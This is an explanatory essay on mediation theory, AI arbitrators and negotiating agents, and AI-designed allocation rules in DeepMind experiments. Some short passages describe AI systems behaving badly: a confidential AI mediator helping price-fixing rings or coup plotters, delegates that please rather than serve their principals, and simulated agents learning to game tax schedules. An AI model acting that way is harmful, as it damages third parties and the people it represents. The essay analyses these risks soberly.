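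A strong state that receives an offer of 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given how often each pairing leads to that offer, the two are equally likely, so fighting has an expected value of (60 + 40)/2 = 50 and the state loses nothing by accepting. Neither type of state gains by lying. A weak state expects 47 if it tells the truth. If it claims to be strong, it gets better offers from weak opponents but risks a disastrous war with strong ones, which also averages 47.

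War breaks out only when both states are strong and the mediator walks out, which has probability 0.16 × 5/8, or 10%. The mediator keeps the risk this low by holding what each state tells it in confidence. If the states told each other the truth directly, even the best arrangement would leave the risk at about 13%, because a strong state would know when its opponent was weak and would then refuse 50.

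An arbitrator with the power to impose terms could do no better than 10%. It would give a strong state 57.5 against a weak one, the weighted average of the mediator's offers of 60 and 50. In this model, at least, a mediator loses nothing by being unable to enforce its proposals.

Two strong states would both prefer 50 to the 40 they expect from a war, so a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to propose an even split instead of walking out. If the mediator always did this, a weak state could raise its expected payoff from 47 to 54.5 by claiming to be strong, and the mediator could learn nothing from such claims. In an online appendix, Hörner and colleagues show that, under the usual procedures in which states report their strength, a mediator who seeks peace in all circumstances does no better than direct talks. They reach this conclusion by a different argument from Kydd's.

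Kydd had objected to models of this kind in 2003. He wrote that the mediator in them is "really an automaton, not an actor with preferences and beliefs", and that no real mediator who wanted to prevent conflict would deliberately cause some. This is a serious objection if the mediator is human, but a computer program could be an automaton. The parties would still have to be able to check that the program running was the one they had agreed to.

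Hörner and colleagues reply that human mediators do sometimes keep a promise to leave. They examined 134 mediation attempts and found that mediators quit after about 42% of the failures. They counted a mediator as having quit if it made no new attempt with the same two parties for at least ten years, so the figure could include mediators who stayed away because nobody invited them back, rather than to carry out a threat.

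The paper's case study of Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, is more persuasive. While mediating in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007, he warned both sides that he would not be available forever, and he suspended the talks when they stalled. The two sides then negotiated with more urgency. He later resigned as envoy to Syria when the parties broke his peace plan. This is good evidence that a respected mediator can credibly threaten to leave, but it's hard to imagine a mediator following a published lottery that would make them leave five times in eight.

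### What even a perfect mediator cannot achieve

A mediator with no aims of its own and complete commitment to its rule will still miss some good deals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a simple sale. A seller owns something that a buyer may want, and each privately knows what it is worth to them. Suppose the two values are independent and could fall anywhere in ranges that overlap. No procedure can then meet all these conditions:

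- The sale goes ahead whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Both people do best by being honest.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gain would be 16.7 per pair, counting zero for pairs who should not trade. The difficulty is that people have to be rewarded for honesty. A buyer who values the item at 60 could claim to value it at 59, which would hardly reduce the chance of a sale. To prevent this, the procedure has to leave a buyer who values the item at 60 better off than one who values it at 59, by about one point times the chance of a sale.

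If every worthwhile sale goes ahead, a buyer with value *v* gets the item with probability *v*/100. Adding up these small advantages from 0 to *v* gives *v*²/200, which is 18 points for the buyer with value 60 and an average of 16.7 across all buyers. Sellers need another 16.7 on average for the same reason. Each pair therefore needs 33.3 points on average, but the sales produce only half of that.

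The best remedy is to give up the least valuable sales. If the procedure allows a sale only when the gain is at least 25, a quarter of the full range, buyers and sellers need about 7 points each to stay honest, and the sales produce about 14.1 points, just enough to cover both. No procedure that meets the other three conditions can do better on average. This one secures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. The rest is lost in cases where, for example, a buyer who values the item at 60 and a seller who values it at 45 make no deal, although both would have been happy with a price of 52.

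In this example, a very simple procedure can do as well as the best possible mediator. The buyer and seller each privately write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. The buyer has a reason to go low and the seller to go high, and in one equilibrium they trade exactly when the gain is 25 or more.

The missing 5/32 does not mean that a mediator is biased or incompetent. The parties would have to relax one of the conditions or bring in better information to recover it. An outsider could subsidise the deals, although the parties might wonder what it wanted in return, or someone could verify each side's claims about its own value. Forcing the parties to take part could also work, but the process would no longer be mediation.

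### What happens with real mediators

Third parties mediated about 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those after 1990, according to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite. Kydd cites work by William Dixon that links mediation in interstate disputes to less escalation and more peaceful settlements. Kydd also cites Barbara Walter, who found that governments and rebels in civil wars were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than alone. These comparisons don't establish how much the mediator contributed, because parties who invite one in may already be readier to settle.

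The evidence on bias is thinner. Kydd cites Patrick Regan's finding that neutral interventions are associated with longer conflicts than biased ones, but Regan studied third-party interventions generally, so his result may have little bearing on mediators who only talk. Christopher Gelpi's study is more relevant to Kydd's theory. It found that in crises between 1918 and 1988, a state that challenged another tended to do worse when the mediator was its own ally, as one would expect if mediators succeed by persuading their allies to give way. But Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have influenced their allies with threats and rewards instead of information.

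Fey and Ramsay tested their prediction on disputes from 1937 to 1985. Earlier work on these data had treated different kinds of mediation alike, so they separated mediators who only passed on information from those who did more. They found that mediators with no independent source of information had no significant effect on the chance of ending a dispute. They also cite a study by Burcu Savun, which found that mediators were more effective when they had access to good outside information.

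The case for independent information is therefore somewhat stronger than the case for bias. None of these studies isolates Kydd's mediator who wants only peace, because a mediator's alliances are much easier to observe than its motives, both for researchers and for the states choosing a mediator.

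## AI arbitrators and negotiators for hire

A human mediator can be tempted to mislead the parties, and nobody can inspect the mediator's mind to check. A program might be less susceptible to that temptation and easier to inspect. Forethought's design sketches describe an AI mediator, an AI arbitrator and an AI auditor that parties would hire for a single deal or dispute, without accepting any of them as a permanent authority.

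### A mediator, an arbitrator and an auditor

In the negotiation service Forethought describes, each party has an AI delegate that reads its documents, asks about its priorities and bargains for it. The delegates deal with each other through a neutral mediator. Each side can give the mediator information in confidence, which the mediator may use to look for a deal but may not pass on. If a tenant would pay up to 1,100 a month and a landlord would accept 1,000, the mediator can suggest 1,050 without revealing either figure. The delegates take the proposal back to the people they represent, who decide whether to accept it.

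A trusted third party would run the mediator. Where the stakes are higher, its code would be open to inspection and cryptography would protect the parties' secrets. The designers want to train it to reach fair outcomes that all the parties want. But, as with the treaty between A and B, someone still has to choose among the deals that both sides would accept. Forethought also acknowledges that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies, and hopes only to make this rare.

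When the parties sign their contract, the AI arbitrator extracts the main terms, and the parties confirm that it has understood them. If a dispute follows, it collects documents, payment records and messages, interviews each side and invites more evidence. It then assesses the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent, commonsense morality and each party's own. Where these conflict, it simulates a debate between them before deciding what is fairest. It gives detailed reasons for its ruling and, where useful, explains which different facts would have changed the result. If the parties have put money in escrow, the ruling can release it automatically.

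Either side can appeal a ruling. A small fee buys a deeper automated review with new evidence, a larger fee brings in human auditors, and the courts are the last resort. Auditors would also check a sample of rulings that nobody appealed. These reviews are a check on the arbitrator, though a richer party can afford more of them.

An agenda is most likely to influence an AI arbitrator through the meaning it gives to "fairest". Suppose a contract charges a builder 10,000 for finishing a day late, but the delay cost the customer nothing. The contract favours the customer, while commonsense morality arguably favours the builder. Whoever sets how the arbitrator weighs the contract against morality decides all such cases in advance, so the parties need to know the weighting before they sign.

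The auditor lets one organisation prove something to another without showing the other its files. For example, a supplier might want to show a buyer that its goods were ethically sourced without naming its factories. The two agree on the questions, and the auditor examines all the supplier's data and asks for anything that seems missing. Both sides get the same report, which also states how confident the auditor is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to mislead it. The service then deletes the data. A dishonest supplier could still build a convincing set of false records, and one of the first projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to tell real surroundings from fake ones.

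### Why Forethought would start small

Forethought concludes that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation needs, and that nobody knows how to make an AI delegate serve its principal's deeper interests rather than simply please them. Language models can do a basic version of most of an arbitrator's steps, but their judgement may be too poor for important cases, and they can't yet resolve conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world. A full AI arbitrator would also have to be verifiably fair, which isn't possible today. Forethought therefore recommends starting with low-stakes matters such as the office thermostat, or running an AI arbitrator alongside a human one, with only the human's ruling taking effect.

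Better security would also create a danger, because a mediator that keeps one party's secrets from the other also keeps them from everyone else. Members of a price-fixing ring distrust one another much as two racing states do, and a confidential auditor could tell them who had broken the agreement. Someone planning a coup needs to know who would join before revealing the plan, and a discreet mediator could find out. Forethought lists both dangers, along with AI companies colluding against the rest of society. In each case, the AI could be impartial between its clients and still help them harm others.

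Forethought still thinks careful development is worthwhile, partly because it expects someone to build these tools anyway and partly because society could use them to organise against the plotters. It admits that whether the benefits outweigh the harms is an open question.

### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

A much narrower service already exists. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, runs private arbitration for businesses and individuals. On 3 November 2025 it announced that customers could use its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

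Both parties have to opt in to AI arbitration. If the respondent refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). The parties send written submissions in rounds of ten business days, with no hearing. The AI summarises their claims and evidence, and they can correct the summaries. The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list, and either party can reject the choice. The arbitrator confirms how the analysis should be structured, the AI drafts an award, and the arbitrator revises it if necessary before issuing it, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

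The protection that human review gives the parties depends on how carefully the arbitrator reads the AI's draft. The arbitrator may rewrite any part of it, but Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* found no firm guidance on how deeply they must examine the case. Under the AAA's general rules, arbitrators are to check AI output against primary sources and keep full control of the decision. But an arbitrator who reviewed every document afresh would use up much of the time the service is meant to save.

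The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, which ties it to the habits of real arbitrators, including their bad habits. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er warns that the system could entrench old biases and leave little room for new legal arguments. If past arbitrators tended to believe large contractors over small ones, the AI could reproduce that bias, and a human arbitrator trained in the same tradition might not notice.

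The AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, based on early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports another AAA claim, that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. That would be a cut of 40–50%, which doesn't fit well with the time savings on the product page.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's AI arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Actual cases therefore can't settle the matter yet. Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, had said the association was "flooded with requests". Both statements may be true, since a party with a weak case or an interest in delay has little reason to accept a faster procedure, even if many opponents ask for it. The AAA still plans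 to extend the service to other kinds of dispute in 2026, though Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) notes that the association itself considers it unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts.

### Who can overturn the award?

There was no award to challenge in court by March, and at the end of May KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) still described the enforceability of such awards as largely untested. In the nearest case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the games company Valve accused a human AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether an arbitrator may use ChatGPT this way.

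Someone who loses an AI-assisted arbitration in the United States may get little help from the courts. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that federal law lets a court cancel an award if the arbitrator was biased, misbehaved or exceeded their powers, but that judges generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubts that one invented citation would be enough to cancel an award. A hidden bias in a model would be even harder to prove. Amy Schmitz, another law professor, questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

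On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 574, which forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The AAA opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). The AAA would presumably argue that it complies with the law because a human makes every decision, but its AI drafts the award, and a court could reasonably see that as part of deciding. Horton had warned that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

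### A pause that depends on the others

AI companies face a version of the race described earlier, and even discussing a pause is risky, because a company that admits it could withstand stopping for six months gives its competitors useful information. Some advocates of AI coordination suggest that each company secretly send its true terms to a language model, which would reveal only whether a deal exists and what it requires. The model would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that hides the data even from the machine's owner. This environment also supplies cryptographic proof of which program is running, which a mediator that relies on a fixed rule needs.

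Three invented companies might send these terms:

| | Longest pause it will accept | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | 6 months | At least one other company pauses |
| **Birch** | 4 months | Both other companies pause |
| **Cedar** | 5 months | Alder pauses |

The companies have told the model to find the longest pause that all three will join. Four months meets every condition, so the model announces a four-month pause. If Cedar had refused any pause, Birch's condition would not have been met, and Alder would have had no partner. The model would announce no deal and delete the offers, and Alder would not know which of the others had refused. If there were only two companies and one refused, the other would know at once.

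The offers have to be binding, like the treaty between A and B. If companies could withdraw afterwards, one might offer a long pause just to learn its rivals' limits.

Secrecy doesn't stop the companies from lying. Suppose Cedar would tolerate five months but prefers three. By giving three as its limit, it shortens the pause from four months to three. The instruction to look for the longest pause also gives the AI an aim, because "nobody pauses" would satisfy all the conditions as well. That aim is not the AI's own agenda as long as all three companies have agreed to it.

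Choosing the model is harder, because the companies that build the strongest language models are the ones that would be negotiating. The chip can prove which model ran, but it can't prove that the model treats its maker like everyone else, and researchers have measured other biases in such models. The companies could run several models and require them to agree, which would help unless the models shared a bias. In this example they don't need a language model, since a short program that anyone can read would find the four months. They would need one if Alder wanted an exception for safety research and Birch defined safety research differently, but judgements of that kind are the hardest to check.

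Even a good deal needs someone to verify that the companies keep it. Forethought's auditor might examine their records, but a company could keep training a model on computers it never disclosed. Customers also have no delegate in the negotiation, even though an agreement among rivals to hold back products may be a cartel rather than a way to make everyone safer.

### Tools for diplomats

States have been more cautious. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) describes a February 2026 session at which Harvard's Belfer Center presented MOVE 37, a project on the use of AI in diplomacy. The team is working on software that researches a topic, checks sources, tracks each country's position, tries out strategies, and provides live transcription and translation. The speakers described prototypes and plans but no treaty negotiated with these tools, and they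 agreed that humans must keep the authority to decide.

Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, named three unsolved technical problems: representing a negotiation that changes as the parties react to one another, handling parties that deliberately mislead, and defining success when many parties want different things. More computing power may help with the first two. Defining success is partly a political question, and an AI that did it alone would be choosing the objective for everyone.

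The session's main example from the United Nations came from Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation. She recalled negotiating its recommendation on the ethics of AI, in talks that involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and said she would have liked more help from AI in mapping where each country stood.

A secretariat that gave every delegation the same map would be acting as a facilitator. If a foreign ministry kept the map to itself, it would have a better adviser, but nobody would expect that adviser to be impartial. Michael McQuade, who runs the programme behind MOVE 37, said AI would give negotiators competitive leverage. Ramos argued that designers should not build these tools to beat the other negotiator. She also warned that models trained on too few languages misrepresent other cultures.

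Human authority may also weaken in practice. Robyn Scott, whose company Apolitical trains public servants, described people "sleeping at the wheel" once a system is usually right. In her survey of 5,000 public servants, more than 90% saw great potential in AI, but only 26% said they understood their country's ethical frameworks for it.

### Is a centre needed at all?

All these services place an AI between the parties, and some economists would question the need for one. Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is local and short-lived, like a shopkeeper's sense that a regular customer is about to move away. People can't put some of it into words, and it shows only in their choices. Prices let them act on what they know without reporting it to anyone. On this view, even an impartial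 coordinator with unlimited computing power would make poor decisions because it would lack this knowledge.

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) applies an idea from the economist Ronald Coase to AI. Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal if bargaining were easy. Usually it isn't, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose blunt rules. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains constantly on their behalf. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, the agents could vote instead, with equal weight for rich and poor.

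In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent finds that the residents of a street have put a price on diesel fumes. Suppose a detour would cost the delivery company £5. Nineteen households would each accept 20p to put up with the truck, and a family whose child has asthma wants £3. The total is £6.80, more than the detour would cost, so the truck takes the detour without any planner needing to know about the child.

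In a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) also envisages agents that negotiate and verify agreements for the people they represent. But such agents weaken part of Hayek's argument, because if an agent can learn what its owner wants and express it as a price, a central system could collect those prices too. The stronger case for Krier's design may be that it spreads power out, so a bad agent harms one person's interests instead of everyone's.

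Easier bargaining doesn't remove the incentive to lie either. Krier discusses homeowners who hold out for absurd sums when a developer wants to build nearby. He suggests that they privately state their minimum prices to a shared program, which makes one offer that pays everyone the same amount. He claims that owners then do best by being honest, but that depends on how the program sets the price. Suppose nine owners would accept £10,000 each and the tenth wants £20,000, while the developer would pay up to £30,000 each. If the program offers everyone the highest stated minimum, the tenth owner can claim £29,000 and all ten will get it. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive.

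### Unequal agents and starting rights

A rich person may be able to afford a better agent. Krier replies that the technology will become cheap, as smartphones did, and that governments could give everyone a basic agent or vouchers for computing power. The comparison with phones is not quite right, because a billionaire's better phone doesn't make anyone else's worse, whereas a better agent's gains in a negotiation over price come from the other side.

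*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, argues that results will depend on how capable the agents are and how firms design and make money from them. An agent that earns commission from sellers has the same conflict of interest as an estate agent. Krier expects customers to abandon such agents, but customers would first have to notice that a better deal had been available.

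Krier expects many of the millions of agents to descend from a few common models, so they could share the same preferences and mistakes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier co-wrote, argues that groups of limited agents might together reach general intelligence and that this possibility needs its own safeguards. A decentralised system can therefore still act in ways that none of its users chose.

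The distribution of starting rights is a deeper problem. In the truck example, the residents had a right to clean air. Suppose instead that the company has a right to use the street, so the residents must pay it £5 to stay away. If the family can afford its full £3, the street can raise £6.80 and the truck still takes the detour, but the residents pay for it. If the family can spare only 50p, the street can raise only £4.30 and the truck comes through. The two cases differ only in how much the family can pay, since the fumes, the child's asthma and the bargaining software are the same in both.

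Krier acknowledges this and calls the distribution of rights a constitutional choice. He would start from existing law and let democratic governments change it. His proposal would shrink the role of central authority but keep the state to enforce contracts and protect people from dangers that no price can cover, such as a terrorist with an engineered virus.

That is a serious limitation if the parties are states. Krier hopes that agents might one day help with disputes between countries, but he also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that a sovereign can break its promises because no higher authority can enforce them. Two governments' agents could agree on a price for polluting a river within seconds, but the governments would still need to agree on who owned the clean water and have someone to make the polluter pay.

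## An AI that sets the rules for sharing resources

Two governments that both claim a river need a rule for dividing its water. Researchers have trained AI systems to write such rules for small economic games. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that learned to divide money among four players. The researchers trained it to win the players' votes because they did not want to build in their own idea of fairness.

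### A game with unequal players

Four people play a ten-round game online. In each round one player, the head player, receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive a smaller amount, such as 2 or 4. In one version all four receive 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the four.

If the rule divides the fund equally, each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, but that player gets back only 0.4, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two racing states.

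Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three that people had designed. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule looks at what fraction of their coins each player contributed, on the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting wealth. If the head player puts in 5 coins out of 10 and the others each put in both of their 2 coins, the fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

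| Rule | Head player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| **Libertarian** | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| **Liberal egalitarian** | 2.5 | 5.0 |

In a first experiment with 756 people, the head player's contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the head player did not. This is unsurprising, since a head player who puts in 5 coins gets back only 2.5.

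### An electorate made of software

The AI needed far more practice than human players could provide, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people, using about 4,000 records of play from pilot games. In the pilots, people's votes had depended mostly on their payouts relative to their endowment (the coins they received each round), so the researchers used a formula based on this to decide how the simulated players voted. If one rule paid a simulated player a full endowment more over a whole game than the other rule did, the player voted for it about 80% of the time.

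The network that designed the rule took the four players' endowments and their contributions in the current round as input, and calculated each player's share of the fund. Only these numbers distinguished one player from another, and the network had no memory of earlier rounds. During training, its rule competed for simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the human designs, and the training adjusted the network to win more of those votes.

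Under the voting formula, moving one coin from a head player with 10 to a player with 2 lowers the head player's relative payout by 0.1 and raises the other player's by 0.5. So although nobody told the system to favour the poor, seeking votes gives it a strong reason to redistribute, at least until the head player stops contributing.

### How people voted

The researchers then recruited 2,508 new players. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the human rules, then voted on which to use in a final round played for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was highest, at 64.5%, when all four players started equal. In the most unequal games it was 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie.

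The learned rule is close to the liberal egalitarian rule but much harsher on low contributors. It returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their endowment. A head player who contributes 3 of 10 coins loses nearly all 3, while a player with 2 coins can meet the same standard by contributing 1.

Most players also preferred the AI's rule to those of human referees. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 62.4% of the 244 people who tried both preferred the AI's rule. The referees had not rewarded poorer players enough for giving generously from the little they had.

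Another comparison shows that favouring the majority can lose a vote. The researchers trained a second network on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. In unequal games it paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The head player could not outvote them but could withhold money, and soon stopped contributing. Everyone ended up with less, and 57.2% of people preferred the original AI rule.

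The researchers still chose the rival rule used in training. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that avoids this choice. It starts with a random rule, lets people vote between two versions, trains on the results and repeats. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong human designs.

### A pool that can run dry

In the 2022 game, players received new coins every round regardless of what they had done before, but overuse can deplete resources such as fish stocks and forests. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a network manages a pool of 200 units over 40 rounds. It allocates units to four players, who keep as many as they like and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200, and if it empties there is nothing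 left to share.

When the manager shared the pool equally, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. When it based each player's share on how much they had just returned, 60% did. But none of those games ended with all four players still taking part, because a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on.

The trained network did better, with 65% of games lasting and all four players active in just over half of those. Players kept about two and a half times as much in total as under the proportional rule, and shared it more equally. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The network typically cut off free riders for one to five rounds, then offered them a generous share to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

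The researchers used these observations to write a simpler rule. When the pool holds *R* units, the rule divides a fraction (*R*/200)²² of them equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. It divides all of a full 200-unit pool equally, but only about a third of a 190-unit pool and almost none of a 150-unit pool. If all four players receive 50 units and return 36, the pool refills. If one player keeps all 50 while the others still return 36, the pool drops to about 151, and that player gets almost nothing in the next round.

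Players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the network, and their earnings were more equal. A retrained network later produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, but the players clearly preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. The test was a little uneven, because the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the network's goal. Even so, the researchers had trained the network to maximise the players' total earnings, an objective they chose in place of votes, and it did worse than the simple rule at giving the players what they wanted.

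Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, extend the idea to networks in which neighbours share many overlapping pools. They tested it only in simulation. Equal sharing destroyed cooperation there too, while a trained planner raised it to nearly 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. They also derived a simpler rule for uneven networks, which protects members with few connections and redistributes from those with many. This rule would treat all states in the same position alike, but that might not reassure a major trading hub.

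### Taxes for simulated workers

An earlier project used no human players. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates four or ten agents that gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The agents are rewarded for after-tax income and penalized for work. Each simulated year, an AI planner sets the same tax rates for all agents and divides the revenue equally among them. The agents and the planner both learn by trial and error.

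Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. The first was the agents' average well-being, with extra weight for low earners, and the second was equality multiplied by productivity. With four agents, the planner scored 8% higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez on the first objective and 12% higher on the second. With ten agents, it scored 2% and 8.6% higher.

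The agents also learned to lower their taxes by changing when they earned income. Under a tax of 50% on the first 100 coins of annual income and 10% on anything above that, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. Earning nothing in the first year and 200 in the second reduces the total to 60. High earners in the simulation discovered this kind of strategy on their own, although not under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income. The AI planner still produced the highest welfare overall.

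It is much less clear that the planner's taxes would suit people. Tacchetti and colleagues note that its rates reached 80% for people with lower incomes, which few voters would accept. Zheng and colleagues could not explain the tax schedules intuitively and said the results were not ready for use as real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage also depends on agents being able to take only the actions listed in the simulation. Its workers cannot emigrate, for example, or vote the planner out.

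Even the ranking of the older policies depended on the objective. Saez's formula always produced higher average well-being than the US-style taxes, but the US-style taxes often scored higher on equality times productivity.

### Three impartial objectives that disagree

The same problem arises in a simpler case, with three countries and no tax system. Suppose A, B and C can share a river's water in three ways. *Fertile* sends most of it to the best farmland, *Equal* gives each country the same harvest, and *Mixed* is a compromise.

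| Plan | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Fertile*** | 14 | 6 | 2 | **22** | 168 | 2 |
| ***Mixed*** | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | **196** | 4 |
| ***Equal*** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

A coordinator that maximises the sum chooses *Fertile*, one that maximises the product chooses *Mixed*, and one that does the best it can for the worst-off country chooses *Equal*. All three are impartial, because swapping A's and C's harvests under any plan would not change that plan's scores.

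The objectives differ in how far one country's gain can make up for another's loss. The sum counts an extra unit the same whichever country gets it. The product counts proportional gains, so raising C from 2 to 4 is worth as much as raising A from 14 to 28. The third objective depends only on the lowest figure, so it ranks 5 for everyone above 100 each for A and B and 4 for C. A supporter of the sum can object that *Equal* wastes almost a third of the possible harvest, and C can reply that a larger harvest doesn't help it if the surplus goes to A.

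They could settle this argument if A were willing to share. Under *Fertile*, A could give 2 units to B and 4 to C, leaving the countries with 8, 8 and 6. All three would then do better than under either of the other plans. But A would have to hand over the grain after the harvest, when it might prefer to keep it, and the countries would still have to agree on how much A owed.

Many researchers define social welfare as the sum of all the agents' returns, as *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) does. That is a reasonable choice for comparing algorithms, but for C it would be the most important decision in the treaty.

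People might choose differently if they did not know which country was theirs. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea from political philosophy in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position were more likely to choose principles for an AI that put the worst-off first. This gives some support to *Equal*, but the choice was not unanimous, and governments, unlike these participants, know which country they represent.

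### What a majority adds, and whom it can neglect

A vote lets the parties choose a plan without first agreeing on a formula for weighing a unit of C's harvest against a unit of A's. If each country has one vote, *Mixed* beats *Fertile* because B and C prefer it, and beats *Equal* because A and B do. Having a say may also make the losers more willing to accept the result. But someone has to decide who votes. If every person had a vote and A had more people than B and C together, *Fertile* would win.

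A fourth plan could give 9 to A, 9 to B and nothing to C. A and B both prefer it to *Mixed*, so it wins by two votes to one. The total is still 18, so A and B gain only by taking C's food. The vote is impartial, since it counts every country equally.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority". They consider the danger smaller in their game because the poor outnumber the rich, as in most real societies. The head player could also withhold coins, whereas C may have nothing that the others need. Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into the objective, much as laws protect minority rights. A guaranteed minimum of 4 for each country would rule out the fourth plan, but the countries would have to agree on that minimum.

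C could also look for an ally. If it offered A 11 and kept 7 for itself, A would switch sides and B would be left with nothing. B could then make its own offer. When a majority can divide a fixed total however it likes, majorities can always form a cycle like the one over the voting age, so the outcome depends on who makes the last proposal.

Some critics think the name "Democratic AI" claims too much. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* to AI researchers calling work on voting "democratic", and an article in Communications of the ACM makes the same complaint about Democratic AI. The players chose between two rules but could not propose a third or argue about either. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the system, agree that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions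 or representatives.

### From four players to states

Players could keep their coins, but they could not leave and set up their own game. States, by contrast, can refuse to join an agreement, and those that contribute most have the most influence when they threaten to leave. In the most unequal version of the game, the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. The fund can reach 25.6 coins with the head player's contribution but only 9.6 without it.

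The option of leaving can also change which plan an impartial formula selects. If A could harvest 6 units without any agreement, it would reject *Equal*, which gives it 5. One standard approach in bargaining theory multiplies the parties' gains over what each would have had alone and chooses the plan with the highest product. If B and C would have had nothing, *Fertile* scores 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 and *Mixed* scores 1 × 7 × 4 = 28. The product was previously highest for *Mixed*, but is now highest for *Fertile*, the plan that A likes best.

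*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) starts from the lack of a central enforcer. It introduces a simulation of the world's climate and economy in which AI agents representing regions negotiate with one another, and it invites researchers to design agreements that the regions will have reasons to keep. This setup is closer to the position of real states than a game in which software divides the money automatically.

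States could also lie about their resources, as they might lie to a mediator about their strength. In the experiment, the software had access to every player's actual endowment. The head player who contributed 5 coins out of 10 received 2.5 under the liberal egalitarian rule. If that player had been able to hide the other 5 coins, the contribution would have looked like 100% of the endowment and the player would have received 4.4. Publishing the rule lets the parties check it, but also lets them work out which figures to misreport.

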